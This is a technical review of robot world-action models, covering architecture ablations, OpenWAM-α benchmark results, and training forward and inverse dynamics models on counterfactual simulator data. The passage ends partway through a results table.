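| GitHub account | OpenWAM | OpenWAM-Official |
| Hugging Face account | OpenWAM-Stanford | OpenWAM |
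| Released weights | One video model | Robot policies and models from the experiments |
| Purpose | Compare generation orders on one video model, and recombine separately trained parts | Compare many design choices, then build a general robot model from the best ones |

The Wang et al. page on Hugging Face links to 46 models. Some can control a robot, such as the version fine-tuned on LIBERO. Others let researchers check individual experiments, such as the one pretrained only on robot data. Yu and colleagues describe the other project as concurrent with and complementary to theirs.

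### Software with interchangeable parts

Wang et al. build every model from an encoder that turns images into latents, one or more networks that process video and actions, and a mask that controls which tokens may attend to which. Their software, OpenWAM-Infra, supports three types of design. A single-system model, like DreamZero, runs video and action tokens through one network. A dual-system model, like LingBot-VA, Fast-WAM or Stanford's OpenWAM, has a separate network for each. A tri-system model adds a vision-language model to help interpret the current scene.

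All the designs train with flow matching. Like UWM, they use independent noise levels for video and actions, so the team can change the order in which a trained model generates the two without retraining it. The same server runs any trained model on a real robot or in any of eight simulated benchmarks.

Wang et al. used RoboTwin 2.0 for their controlled experiments, which they call OpenWAM-Study. In the full version, they train models on 2,500 demonstrations in clean scenes and 25,000 in heavily randomized ones, then test them in both kinds of scene. In a harder version, they train models only on the clean scenes but still test them in both.

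The published scores differ by multiples of 0.02 points, which is consistent with 5,000 trials in each kind of scene. If there were that many trials, random variation in them would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.8 points between two designs. The team does not report how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so slightly larger gaps could also be due to chance.

### What the video model passes on

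The first experiment tested the same dual-system design with four pretrained video models, which had 1.3, 2, 5 and 14 billion parameters. Success on the full version of RoboTwin rose with each increase in size, but Wan2.2-5B scored only 1.4 points below the 14-billion-parameter model. DreamZero's performance fell far more with a similar reduction in size, perhaps because its test relied less on demonstrations of the same tasks. Wang et al. acknowledge that the four models also differ in architecture and training data, so size may not explain the whole trend.

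The team then asked whether the video model should predict latents designed for reconstructing images. Networks such as DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2.1 learn features that help recognize what is in an image, without having to reproduce every pixel. To test only the effect of the representation, the team kept Wan2.2's architecture but started it from random weights each time.

DINOv3's features have 768 numbers at each position and V-JEPA's have 1,024, compared with 48 for Wan2.2's autoencoder. Both did worse than FLUX.2's image autoencoder when used directly. After the team compressed them to 48 numbers, both did much better than FLUX.2, and DINOv3 almost matched Wan2.2. Wan2.2 still had the advantage of an autoencoder that had learned to compress video over time, while the others averaged every four frames. Compact features that capture the content of a scene therefore look like a serious alternative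 to Wan2.2's latents, which Stanford used throughout.

### Separate networks, connected by attention

The next comparison varied how much of the network video and actions share. These are average success rates on the full version of RoboTwin, in per cent:

| Design | Success |
|---|---|
| One shared network | 85.50 |
| One network, with separate feed-forward layers for actions | 84.63 |
| Two networks with shared attention | 92.36 |
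| Two networks, with actions reading video features | 88.25 |
| The same, but action errors cannot change the video network | 91.85 |
| Two networks, with video generated before actions | 87.95 |
| Two networks with shared attention, plus a vision-language model | 92.60 |

Giving actions their own network added almost seven points, but giving them only their own feed-forward layers added nothing. Extra parameters therefore help in some parts of the model but not in every part, and actions seem to need their own attention weights as well. The vision-language model made no clear difference.

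When the action network read video features without sending anything back, success rose by 3.6 points if the video network was not trained on action errors. Learning to control the robot may damage useful features the video network already has. A robot can evidently do well with a video network trained only to predict video, as long as the action network can read its features.

Wang et al. then kept the two networks with shared attention and changed the mask between them:

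| Attention between video and actions | Clean | Randomized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.08 | 86.74 | 87.41 |
| Video attends to actions | 87.92 | 87.34 | 87.63 |
| Actions attend to video | 92.98 | 91.80 | 92.39 |
| Both | 92.50 | 91.80 | 92.15 |

Letting actions attend to video added about five points. Letting video attend to actions had almost no effect, whether or not actions could attend to video. After pretraining on robot and human data, however, the models did better on both versions of RoboTwin when video and actions could attend to each other than when only actions could attend to video. Wang et al. suggest that the demonstrations alone were too few for the model to learn how each stream should use the other.

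### Does finished video help?

The model that generated video before actions scored 4.4 points below the one that generated them together. Wang et al. also tested generation order within a single trained model, by letting one output lose its noise earlier than the other. If s is the share of steps completed, one set of schedules moves the leading output ahead by

f_α(s) = αs / (1 + (α − 1)s)

and another keeps the lagging output at pure noise until a chosen share o of the steps is over:

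h_o(s) = max((s − o)/(1 − o), 0)

Wang et al. tried α from 4 to 32 and o from 0.2 to 0.8, with either video or actions denoised ahead of the other. None of these schedules beat denoising both at the same rate. They take this as support for Fast-WAM's hypothesis that video prediction helps mainly by teaching the model useful representations during training.

A simpler possible explanation for the results is that some schedules denoise the actions too coarsely. With ten steps and o = 0.8, the lagging output goes from pure noise to clean in the last two steps. With α = 32, the leading output gets 78% of the way through its schedule in the first step. Leading with video worked better in the first set of schedules, and leading with actions worked better in the second. In both cases, the better order left the actions with evenly spaced steps.

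Stanford's VTA uses 20 steps each for video and actions, so these results are weak evidence against it. They also can't show whether a robot needs generated video at all, because every schedule generates it.

ImageWAM takes a middle course by predicting a single future picture instead of a clip. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ImageWAM* that this exposes the action network to fewer of the distorted shapes and layouts that can appear in generated video. In the results Wang et al. collected, ImageWAM scored 93.4% on the full version of RoboTwin without robot pretraining, compared with 91.9% for Fast-WAM. On LIBERO-Plus, ImageWAM scored 83.1% and Fast-WAM 51.5%. The systems differ in other ways, but ImageWAM's scores show that a robot can do well without generating a whole clip.

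### What 600 hours of pretraining added

To measure the value of pretraining, Wang et al. compared a model with no pretraining to three models pretrained on 600 hours of data each. One used only robot recordings, from RoboCOIN. The other two used 250 hours of robot recordings and 350 hours of first-person video of people, from EgoDex. One of these trained on the human video first and then on the robot recordings, while the other trained on both together. All four models then received the same training on RoboTwin's clean scenes.

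Pretraining brought a modest gain in clean scenes and a large one in randomized scenes. The model trained only on robot data did best in clean scenes, while the two also trained on human video did better in randomized ones. The order of training made little difference. Human video probably helps by showing more varied places and objects, and robot data by showing which commands produce which movements.

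The team's final model, OpenWAM-α, scored 93.6% on the full version of RoboTwin after about 6,400 hours of pretraining, only 1.5 points more than the similar model in the mask experiment, which had no such pretraining. On the harder version, it scored 48.7% in randomized scenes, compared with 1.9% for Fast-WAM, which has the same video model but no robot pretraining. The comparison with Fast-WAM is rough because OpenWAM-α's task training also included random changes to image colours.

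### OpenWAM-α

OpenWAM-α combines the choices that did well in the study. It uses Wan2.2-5B for video, a one-billion-parameter network for actions, attention in both directions, and the same noise schedule for both outputs. The team trained it on 128 NVIDIA H200 chips for about seven days. That is twice as many chip-hours as Stanford used for video pretraining, although Stanford's B200 chips are newer.

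Of the training frames, 30% come from first-person human video, 40% from real-robot recordings and 30% from simulated robot recordings. The team started with about 14,300 hours and cut this to 6,400 by removing faulty or uninformative footage and sampling from the rest. For example, they removed human video with the hands out of view and the motionless stretches at the start and end of robot recordings.

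Different robots have different controls, so the model represents every action as a list of 80 numbers. Each of two arms gets 34: three for position, six for rotation, one for a gripper and 24 for a hand with fingers. The other 12 are for extras such as a moving base. The training loss excludes numbers that a robot doesn't use, and human video is used only to train the video prediction.

The team fine-tuned OpenWAM-α separately for each benchmark except LIBERO-Plus, on which it tested the LIBERO model. The table gives the success rates in per cent, alongside the best score among the other systems the team compared.

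| Benchmark | Robot | OpenWAM-α | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | One arm | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | One arm | 69.2 | 89.0 |
| VLABench | One arm | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| RoboTwin, full | Two arms | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| RoboTwin, clean training only | Two arms | 69.0 | 77.1 |
| RoboDojo | Two arms | 11.9 | 19.3 |
| RoboCasa365 | One arm on a moving base | 38.2 | 57.4 |
| EBench | Two arms on a moving base | 49.4 | 45.6 |
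| RoboCasa-GR1 | Humanoid with fingered hands | 60.5 | 64.5 |

These are strong results for one design, but Wang et al. are generous in describing its 19-point gap to the best result on RoboCasa365 as marginal.

On LIBERO-Plus, OpenWAM-α scored 97.0% under changed lighting but only 33.8% when the camera moved and 39.8% with noisy images. Wang et al. attribute the low scores to limited single-arm training data and to latents designed to reproduce pixels. The data explanation is plausible, since DROID, one of only two single-arm sources, used fixed camera positions. The latents are a less convincing cause, because Huawei's Faster-WAM also builds on Wan2.2 and did far better with a moved camera. OpenWAM-α's training on LIBERO also omitted the random colour changes used in pretraining, which may have made it more sensitive to image quality.

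Wang et al. conclude that world-action models fit familiar conditions better and that VLAs generalize better to new ones. Their cleanest evidence is a comparison of Fast-WAM with StarVLA, a VLA that also has no robot pretraining. StarVLA scored 74.1% on LIBERO-Plus, well ahead of Fast-WAM. But ImageWAM, a world-action model also without robot pretraining, scored nine points higher than StarVLA. Individual systems seem to differ more than the two types do in general.

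The real-robot results are encouraging. On six tasks with a single Franka arm, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 99 of 120 trials, LingBot-VA in 93 and π0.5 in 66. Chance could easily explain its lead over LingBot-VA, but not its lead over π0.5. On 18 tasks with three kinds of two-armed robot, OpenWAM-α succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 12.8% for π0.5. It never succeeded on seven of those tasks, and almost half of its successes came from two others, storing something in a safe and stacking bowls.

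The team also fine-tuned the model for a robot with fingered hands that was absent from its pretraining. The model put every shuttlecock into a tube in six of ten trials, compared with two of ten for π0.5. When the team changed the objects or surroundings, the model succeeded in four of 15 trials and π0.5 in three.

OpenWAM-α takes about 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk and the latents for future video on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds without generating video, though the hardware and software differ. Speed may therefore be a weaker reason to skip video than it appeared from Fast-WAM's own comparison.

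### The two projects side by side

Differences are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the choice in the first column did better. Stanford's figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites, except in the rows on separate networks and pretraining, which use LIBERO-Long. Wang et al.'s figures are from the full version of RoboTwin unless noted.

| Choice | Stanford | Wang et al. |
|---|---|---|
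| Separate action network, compared with one shared network | +3.0 for Joint, +5.0 for VTA | +6.9 |
| Attention both ways, compared with none | −0.4 | +4.7 |
| Only video attends to actions, compared with no attention | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Video first, compared with both together | +1.0 | −4.4 |
| Robot-video pretraining, compared with original Wan2.2 | +29.4 for VTA, +34.4 for Joint | Modest in clean scenes, large in randomized scenes (clean training only) |

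The two projects' results agree most clearly on separate networks, which cut failures by about 47% in both when the model generates video and actions together. Wang et al.'s result with separate feed-forward layers also makes it less likely that Stanford's gain came from extra parameters alone.

The projects reached different conclusions about whether actions need to attend to future video. LIBERO may be too easy to show the benefit, since Stanford's Decoupled program fails only 2% of the time there, while Wang et al.'s model without attention between the streams fails 12.6% of the time on RoboTwin. Stanford's VTA, which also lets actions use future video, had 29% fewer failures than Decoupled, not far from the 40% reduction Wang et al. found when they let actions attend to video.

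But RoboTwin's difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Standard Fast-WAM also blocks attention between future video and actions, yet it did slightly better there than Fast-WAM-Joint.

One possible cause is that the masks hide different things. Fast-WAM's action network can still get information about the current image through the video network, whereas Wang et al. describe their strictest mask as blocking all attention between the two streams. Their robot still succeeds 87% of the time, which it could not do without seeing the table, so the current image must reach the actions somehow. If it does so less effectively than in Fast-WAM, part of the five-point loss comes from having less information about the current scene. It should be possible to check this in Wang et al.'s released code.

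Access to history could also matter. Stanford's Decoupled program can use a long history, whereas OpenWAM-α starts from the current image alone. If the study's models also started from only the current image, they would have had more to gain from future video, which can show which part of a task is under way.

The two projects may disagree about generating video first because both train the action stage on recorded video and later replace it with generated video, which probably has more errors on RoboTwin than on LIBERO. Fast-WAM-IDM, which adds noise to the recorded video, scored about three points higher on RoboTwin than Wang et al.'s video-first model. Wang et al. don't describe adding noise, so adding it to their model would be a simple test of this explanation. Stanford's robot-video pretraining is a less likely explanation, because VTA also beat Joint when both started from the original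 Wan2.2.

Joint may also be at a disadvantage in Stanford's comparison. Its two noise schedules are related by exactly Wang et al.'s first formula, with α = 5 and actions in the lead. Wang et al. tested α = 4 and α = 8, also with actions in the lead, and both did worse than equal schedules. Some of that loss may come from uneven action steps, which Stanford's Joint doesn't have, so the result may not fully apply to it. Still, the result is a good reason to retest Joint with equal schedules before concluding that VTA is better.

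Wang et al.'s results are also evidence against the idea that ATV scored low because showing commands to the video network during training harms the robot's control. In their experiments, letting the video network see commands made almost no difference before pretraining and helped afterwards. The cause may instead be specific to ATV's two-stage training, in which the video network always receives finished commands.

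The pretraining results are easier to reconcile. Wang et al. fine-tuned OpenWAM-α on about 2.7 million examples for LIBERO and 30 million for RoboTwin, while Stanford used 100,000 per LIBERO suite. Wang et al. found that pretraining gave a modest gain in familiar scenes, which fits the view that Stanford's much larger gain partly reflects its brief training on the tasks.

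## Learning from actions the demonstrators did not take

Suppose a robot closes its gripper two centimetres short of the frying pan's handle and then raises its arm. The pan stays where it is, and a good forward dynamics model should predict that. But people recording demonstrations rarely miss, so a model trained only on their recordings is trained on little evidence of what happens after a miss. Yu and colleagues collected that evidence in simulation by returning to moments in the demonstrations and executing different commands. They then trained inverse and forward dynamics models on the results, separately from the four programs.

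### Two worlds with the same demonstrations

Yang Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that demonstrations alone can't settle what an untried action would do. Yang Yu works at Nanjing University and isn't part of the Stanford team. The proof compares two imaginary worlds that differ only in the effect of an action no demonstrator takes. For the pan, they could look like this:

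| | Grip the handle and lift | Close short of the handle and lift |
|---|---|---|
| World A | Pan rises | Pan stays on the stove |
| World B | Pan rises | Pan rises |

If every demonstrator grips the handle, both worlds produce identical recordings, so no learning method can distinguish the worlds from these recordings, however many there are. A person would rule out World B immediately, but only by using experience from outside the demonstrations. Pretraining gives a video model some of the same information, since web video presumably shows people dropping and missing things. But that video doesn't include robot commands, so the model still has to learn which commands lead to a miss.

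The proof assumes an ideal learner with unlimited data, so it shows that information is missing but not how inaccurate a real network's predictions will be. There is some reason to expect those predictions to lean towards success, because in demonstrations the gripper repeatedly closes near an object and the object rises. A network that is insensitive to a small change in the command will predict that the pan rises.

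Demonstrations can also mislead when they include both actions. Suppose the pan is stuck to the burner half the time, and the demonstrator can tell but the robot's cameras can't. The demonstrator lifts the pan when it is loose and leaves it alone when it is stuck. Every lift in the recordings succeeds, so a model could conclude that lifting always works, even though a robot that always tried to lift the pan would fail half the time.

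The remedy for both problems is to choose some actions regardless of what the demonstrator would have done, and record the results. Yang Yu shows the potential benefit with a small example. A familiar action earns half a point, while an untried one earns a full point in one possible world and nothing in the other. A learner that picks the untried action with probability p loses, on average, (1 − p)/2 points in the good world and p/2 in the bad one, so whatever p is, it loses at least a quarter of a point in one of them. Trying the untried action once reveals which world it is, so the learner can avoid that loss from then on.

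### Predicted grasps that never happened

Released video models make this kind of mistake. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but a model that received the same commands predicts a successful grasp.

WorldOracle is a benchmark of 335 recordings of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Around 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings fail. Each model receives the first image and the recorded movements, and generates a video for comparison with what really happened. A vision-language model checks whether each predicted outcome matches the real one, for example whether the gripper is holding the fruit.

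Duan and colleagues tested five models on recordings from a two-armed AgiBot robot. In the first 30 seconds, the best model scored 72.5 out of 100 for getting outcomes right, and the other four scored between 51 and 56. Over the full recordings, which last about two minutes, the best fell to 60.3 and the others to between 33 and 42. About 20% of the attempts in this robot's training data included failures, so adding some failures to the training data evidently does not fully prevent these errors.

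All seven models in the study followed the arm better than the objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for keeping the arm in the right place and 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. In one test, a model moved the arm almost correctly but left a drawer open that the real robot had closed.

WorldOracle's outcome score covers every kind of wrong outcome, so it doesn't give the rate at which models predict success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that rate in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the commands in successful LIBERO demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, then ran the altered commands to see which ones failed. Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts actions, future images and a success value, gave values above 0.5 to about 80% of 484 verified failures on LIBERO-Goal. The commands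 barely affected its values, which were on average only about 0.002 higher for successful runs than for failed ones.

### What the models receive

The dynamics models Yu and colleagues built for this purpose work from very little information. Write o₀ for the current images and q for the robot's proprioception. As before, O is the future video and A the future actions. The two local-context models are

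p(A | O, o₀, q) for the inverse dynamics model (IDM)

p(O | A, o₀, q) for the forward dynamics model (FDM)

Neither receives the instruction, earlier images or past commands. A full-context IDM, p(A | O, C), receives all three, as the action stage of video-then-action (VTA) does.

Like the four programs, both models learn by denoising, but each denoises only one output. The IDM receives the recorded video without noise, and its training loss covers only the commands. The FDM receives the recorded commands without noise, and its loss covers only the video. In use, a video predictor's finished latents can be fed to a separately trained IDM, provided both use the same autoencoder and the same kind of commands.

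Leaving out the instruction should do little harm, since it doesn't affect the physics. Leaving out the history is riskier because, as the LingBot-VA team argued, the current view may not show whether the gripper is already holding something. OpenWAM's proprioception partly solves this problem, because it includes the positions of the two fingers, and fingers that have stopped before closing fully are usually holding an object. Other information is harder to recover, such as whether a drawer seen in a single image is still sliding. Yu and colleagues treat whether the local inputs always suffice as a question for experiments.

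What a model receives is a separate choice from which recordings it learns from. An IDM without access to the instruction can still train entirely on demonstrations, and one with access to everything can train on failed and random movements. The team trained these combinations:

| Model | Demonstrations only | Counterfactual data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context IDM | Yes | No | Yes |
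| Local-context IDM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local-context FDM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The forward models all receive the same inputs, so comparing them measures only the effect of the data. The effect of the inputs appears when the team reuses the inverse models on new tasks.

It may seem odd that an IDM needs to learn from other actions, because the future video already shows the movement. The reason is that what an IDM learns depends on how often each action appears in its training data. Yang Yu writes this using Bayes' rule. For an observation o, a future y and a possible action a,

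p(a | o, y) = π(a | o) p(y | o, a) / Σ_b π(b | o) p(y | o, b)

where π(a | o) is how often the demonstrators take that action, p(y | o, a) is how likely the action is to produce that future, and the sum runs over all possible actions b.

Suppose that, from some position, demonstrators reach straight ahead 95% of the time and sideways 5% of the time. The predicted video is slightly blurred, and matches 20% of straight reaches and 80% of sideways ones. An ideal IDM trained on these demonstrations would give a straight reach a probability of (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80), or 83%. If both movements were equally common in its training data, the probability would be 20%. The IDM could identify either movement from a perfectly clear video, however rarely demonstrators made it, but predicted video often isn't perfectly clear.

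### LIBERO-Long-CF

The team's dataset of alternative actions, LIBERO-Long-CF (CF for "counterfactual"), covers the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. A simulator can save its complete state, including the position of every object, and restore it repeatedly. Yu and colleagues restored states from the demonstrations and ran altered commands from those states. The dynamics models train on the resulting images, proprioception and commands, but never receive the simulator's internal state.

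| | Demonstrations | LIBERO-Long-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 500 | 32,000 |
| Recordings per task | 50 | 3,200 |
| Commands per recording | 276 on average | 128 |
| Total commands | 138,090 | 4,096,000 |
| Robot time | 1.92 hours | 56.9 hours |

Each segment lasts 6.4 seconds, as long as eight of OpenWAM's usual action chunks. It doesn't need to complete the task or have a success label, because even a recording of a missed grasp correctly shows what happens when the gripper closes on air.

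The alterations range from stopping the arm to giving it random commands:

| Alteration | Share of segments |
|---|---|
| Changes to the gripper's state or timing | 31.3% |
| Arm or gripper commands held for random lengths of time | 25.0% |
| Steady pushes or short pulses along particular axes | 12.5% |
| Noisy or random arm commands | 12.5% |
| Stopped, slowed or enlarged arm movement | 9.4% |
| Reversed or redirected movement | 6.3% |
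| Added rotation about the vertical axis | 3.1% |

The emphasis on the gripper is sensible because opening it half a second early can make the robot drop a bowl, while shifting the arm's path by a centimetre often changes little.

Three-quarters of the segments start from states along a demonstration. In the rest, the robot first makes an extra altered movement, and the segment starts from the resulting state. In the starts of this second kind that the team analysed, the gripper was on average 3.3 centimetres from the demonstrated path, though in half of them it was less than two centimetres away. Objects had also moved outside their demonstrated positions in 61.6% of these starts. The models therefore train on some scenes that a robot might create by making a mistake.

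Random movements are useful for learning about objects only if the robot touches something. The gripper touched an object or fixture in 90.4% of the segments the team measured, grasped something in 50.0%, and left the objects arranged differently from the unaltered run in 72.3%. If every detected grasp also counts as contact, the gripper touched something without grasping it in about 40% of segments. Some of those will be pushes, but many should be failed grasps like the missed pan handle, which the demonstrations lack.

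The data is still less varied than its size suggests. All 32,000 segments come from ten tasks and use the same objects and rooms as the demonstrations. Many also share a starting state. Yu and colleagues don't report the number of distinct starting states, but if each one has 16 branches, as in their forward-model test, there are about 2,000.

### How the models train on it

The team compared three kinds of training data: demonstrations only, counterfactual data only, and a mixture. The mixture is

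D = (1 − η) D_demonstrations + η D_counterfactual

with η = 0.6, so 60% of training examples come from LIBERO-Long-CF and 40% from demonstrations. Simply pooling the two sets would have made the counterfactual share about 97%. If sampling is even within each set, the model trains on each demonstrated command about 20 times as often as on each counterfactual one. That keeps it accurate on smooth, purposeful movements, which are the ones a robot mostly has to make.

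Although many segments share a start, the training loss treats each transition separately. For the FDM it is

L = E ‖v(Z_τ | o₀, q, A, τ) − u‖²

which is the loss the four programs use for video, with the FDM's own inputs. No term compares the predictions for two branches or penalizes the model for making them alike.

The shared starts still push the model to use the commands. Suppose 16 different movements from the same state lead to 16 different outcomes. The current image is the same in every case, so only the commands can help the model predict which outcome follows. If a state appears with only one movement, the model can fit the recording just as well by memorizing what comes next, without using the commands. Xu and colleagues make the same argument for their method.

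Yang Yu proves a bound that puts a number on this. A predictor that ignores the action has an average error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted outcomes, of at least

I(A; Y | H)

This is the mutual information between action and outcome given the history H, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is zero when there is only one action per state. With 16 equally likely actions whose outcomes never coincide, it is log₂ 16, or four bits.

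### Sixteen futures from one start

Yu and colleagues tested the forward models on 2,560 counterfactual futures, with 16 branches from each of 160 starts across the ten tasks. The team kept all branches from the same start in the same data split, so the models hadn't trained on any branches from the test starts.

The team measured the squared difference between the predicted and real images. It also checked whether the prediction for each set of commands was closer to the real outcome of those commands than to the other outcomes from the same start. A model that ignored the commands would get this right 50% of the time with two outcomes and 6.25% with 16. The last two columns are in per cent.

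| Training data | Image error (× 10⁻³) | Right outcome of 2 | Right outcome of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 14.35 | 68.3 | 21.1 |
| Counterfactual data only | 9.40 | 93.6 | 71.3 |
| Mixture | 9.62 | 91.8 | 67.7 |

Demonstrations evidently taught the model something about other actions, since 21.1% is well above chance. But counterfactual data more than tripled that figure and reduced the image error by 34.5%. The error is squared, so the typical difference between predicted and real pixels fell by 19%. The identification score is more informative than the image error, because a model can get most of a picture right by copying the stove and the table.

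Yang Yu recommends testing a model's predictions for several specified actions from the same state. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, found that the field has hardly measured how well models predict the results of alternative actions. Robots that choose between candidate movements, as in UVA's block-pushing test, need this ability. Yu and colleagues haven't yet reported a trial in which a robot uses OpenWAM's forward model to choose its actions.

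The 71.3% figure may overstate how well the model predicts what happens to objects. Different commands usually put the arm in different places, and the arm takes up a lot of the picture. A model could often identify the right outcome from the arm alone, even if it wrongly showed the pan rising after a missed grasp. This is plausible because WorldOracle's models predicted arms much better than objects. Yu and colleagues could check by scoring only the pixels that show objects, or by comparing branches in which the arm moves identically and only the gripper differs.

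The test also favours the models trained on counterfactual data, because its altered movements were generated in the same ways as those in their training data. A fair part of the gain may come from training on jerky, random commands in these ten scenes. A useful further test would leave one kind of alteration, such as early release, out of training and check whether a model trained on the others can predict its effects.

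The mixture scored slightly worse than counterfactual data alone on this test, but it looks like the better choice overall. Adding demonstrations to the training data cut the FDM's image error on real demonstrations from 7.34 to 1.86 (× 10⁻³) and the IDM's error in gripper position from 1.76 to 0.44 centimetres. On counterfactual movements, the IDM's position error rose only from 1.17 to 1.22 centimetres. The gains on demonstrations may be overstated if the models were tested on recordings they had trained on, but they are large.

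### Learning from failed attempts

An exact state is hard to restore outside a simulator. A more convenient source of bad actions is the robot's own failed attempts at tasks it hasn't mastered. *FACT* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world-action model on such attempts.

FACT generates actions first, then predicts the video and task-progress score that should result. OpenWAM's action-then-video program follows the same order but without the progress score. The robot can skip video prediction when it acts, or generate several candidate actions and use the progress score to choose one. Peng and colleagues report that the model improves as they add failure data and becomes less likely to predict success after bad actions.

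A policy learns by copying, so if it trains on a failed run in which the gripper closes early, it learns to close the gripper early. According to the code's documentation, Peng and colleagues therefore leave the actions in failed runs out of the imitation loss, but still train the model to predict the failed video and a lower progress score. OpenWAM's separate IDM doesn't need this precaution, because a missed grasp is still a valid training example for it.

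When Xu and colleagues trained a model on altered grasps for RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it became better at distinguishing good actions from bad but worse at the tasks. After 5,000 updates, its successes fell from 28 to 17 out of 30 at opening a drawer, and from 30 to 23 at closing a double door. Leaving failed actions out of the action loss, much as FACT does, raised successes to 20 and 30. The drawer improvement could easily be chance, but the door improvement probably isn't.

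Xu and colleagues also compared the two sources of failures. They trained one model on altered demonstrations that had failed and another on failures by the robot's own policy, with the same number of failures per task and the same amount of training. On average, the first model valued successful actions 0.124 higher than failed ones, while the second valued them only 0.014 higher. This supports OpenWAM's approach of branching from demonstrated states, though the comparison somewhat favors the first model because the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration as its training data.

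The full method, CureWM, combines failed and successful altered runs with the original training data. On LIBERO-Goal, the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes averaged 38% across four training runs, down from about 80%. In the training run described in most detail, the model also wrongly rated more successful runs as failures, 38% compared with 31% before. On LIBERO-Long, where the method used no altered runs for training, it made almost no difference, and the model rated nearly everything as a failure both before and after.

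CureWM also worked on a real robot arm, which suggests that counterfactual data doesn't have to come from a simulator. Xu and colleagues tested the models on picking up and placing a cup, with 15 failures in each of two evaluations. A model trained only on successes predicted something closer to success in 27 of the 30 failures, while two models trained with CureWM did so in 10 and 12.

### One model for three jobs

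OpenWAM's dynamics models are separate networks, so a robot that used a policy, an IDM and an FDM would need three large models. Yu and colleagues also trained a single checkpoint to do all three jobs. Demonstrations for the policy make up 60% of its training examples, and examples for the local-context IDM and local-context FDM make up 20% each. Half of the examples for each dynamics job are counterfactual, or 20% of the total.

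The Stanford team compared the single OpenWAM checkpoint with UVA, which also combines the three jobs. OpenWAM succeeded in 92.8% of LIBERO-Long trials and UVA in 88.0%. If each figure comes from 500 trials, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the gap is weak evidence about which design is better, because OpenWAM has about 14 times as many parameters and had far more video pretraining.

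OpenWAM's dedicated policies do better still, scoring between 95.4% and 97.8%. The team's explanation is that only 60% of the single model's training goes to the policy. These are the results on counterfactual movements, where the errors in gripper position and rotation come from executing the IDM's commands in the simulator:

| Model | FDM image error (× 10⁻³) | IDM position error | IDM rotation error |
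|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, counterfactual data only | 9.40 | 1.17 cm | 3.60° |
| Separate models, mixture | 9.62 | 1.22 cm | 3.68° |
| Single OpenWAM checkpoint | 14.16 | 1.73 cm | 3.55° |
| UVA | 15.14 | 3.57 cm | 12.99° |

The single checkpoint beats UVA on every measure and matches the separate models on rotation. But its image error is 14.16, almost the same as the 14.35 of the separate FDM trained only on demonstrations. By this measure, combining the three jobs removed nearly all the benefit of counterfactual data for forward prediction.

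The order reverses on real demonstrations, where the single checkpoint has an image error of 0.58, compared with 1.86 for the separate FDM trained on the mixture and 2.79 for UVA. Yu and colleagues caution that this error measures how well the model fits demonstrations, some of which it may have seen when it was trained as a policy.

Both results make sense given that 80% of the single model's examples are demonstrations. Only 10% are counterfactual examples for the FDM, compared with 60% for the separate FDM trained on the mixture. The three jobs may also interfere because they share the same weights. Training the single model for longer, on as many counterfactual FDM examples as the separate model, would show whether it only needs more of them.

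## Reusing an action model on new tasks, October and November 2026

If an inverse dynamics model (IDM) can infer from a video how the arm has to move, a robot should be able to learn a new task by changing only the model that generates the video. Yu and colleagues tested this on four tasks from LIBERO-90. They trained IDMs on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, froze their weights, and connected them to video predictors adapted to each new task. They published the results in October and revised several of them in November.

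The team chose new tasks that differ from the LIBERO-Long tasks in different ways:

| Task | Goal | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Stack two bowls and put the stack in a tray | Combination of skills |
| 74 | Put a book in the left compartment of a desk caddy | Destination of a familiar movement |
| 21 | Turn on the stove and put the frying pan on it | Object and grasp |
| 45 | Same as Task 21 | Object, grasp, scene and layout |

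For each new task, the team trained a complete video-then-action (VTA) policy on demonstrations and used only its video stage as the video predictor. All the IDMs used the same predictor on a given task, so their scores are directly comparable. For reference, the team also tested the complete VTA policy trained on the new task and the original LIBERO-Long VTA policy without further training.

### Task 21, chunk by chunk

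At the start of a trial, the simulator sets out the stove and the frying pan, and the cameras record the first images. The video predictor receives these images, the robot's proprioception and the instruction, and generates four latent frames showing how the next 0.8 seconds should look. In the first chunk, they might show the gripper moving towards the stove's knob.

The predictor passes these latent frames to the IDM, but none of its internal activations. A local-context IDM produces 16 commands from these frames, the current images and the proprioception. A full-context IDM also uses the instruction and the history.

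The robot executes all 16 commands, and the cameras record the result. The new images join the predictor's history, while the local-context IDM keeps no record of earlier chunks. Once the stove is on, the predictor should show the gripper reaching for the pan's handle. The local-context IDM has no information that the pan belongs on the stove. It only has to find commands that reproduce the next 0.8 seconds of video.

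### The two sets of results

The table gives success rates in per cent. In cells with two figures, the first is from October and the second from November. "Mixture" means 60% counterfactual data and 40% demonstrations. Each new task had 50 trials, and LIBERO-Long had 500.

| Action model | Training data | Task 64 | Task 74 | Task 21 | Task 45 | Average of the four | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
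| Full-context IDM | Demonstrations | 88 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 44.5 | 97.8 |
| Full-context IDM | Mixture | 54 | 92 | 4 | 38 | 47.0 | 92.2 |
| Local-context IDM | Demonstrations | 36 → 80 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 6 | 0 → 2 | 21.5 → 44.5 | 25.8 → 92.6 |
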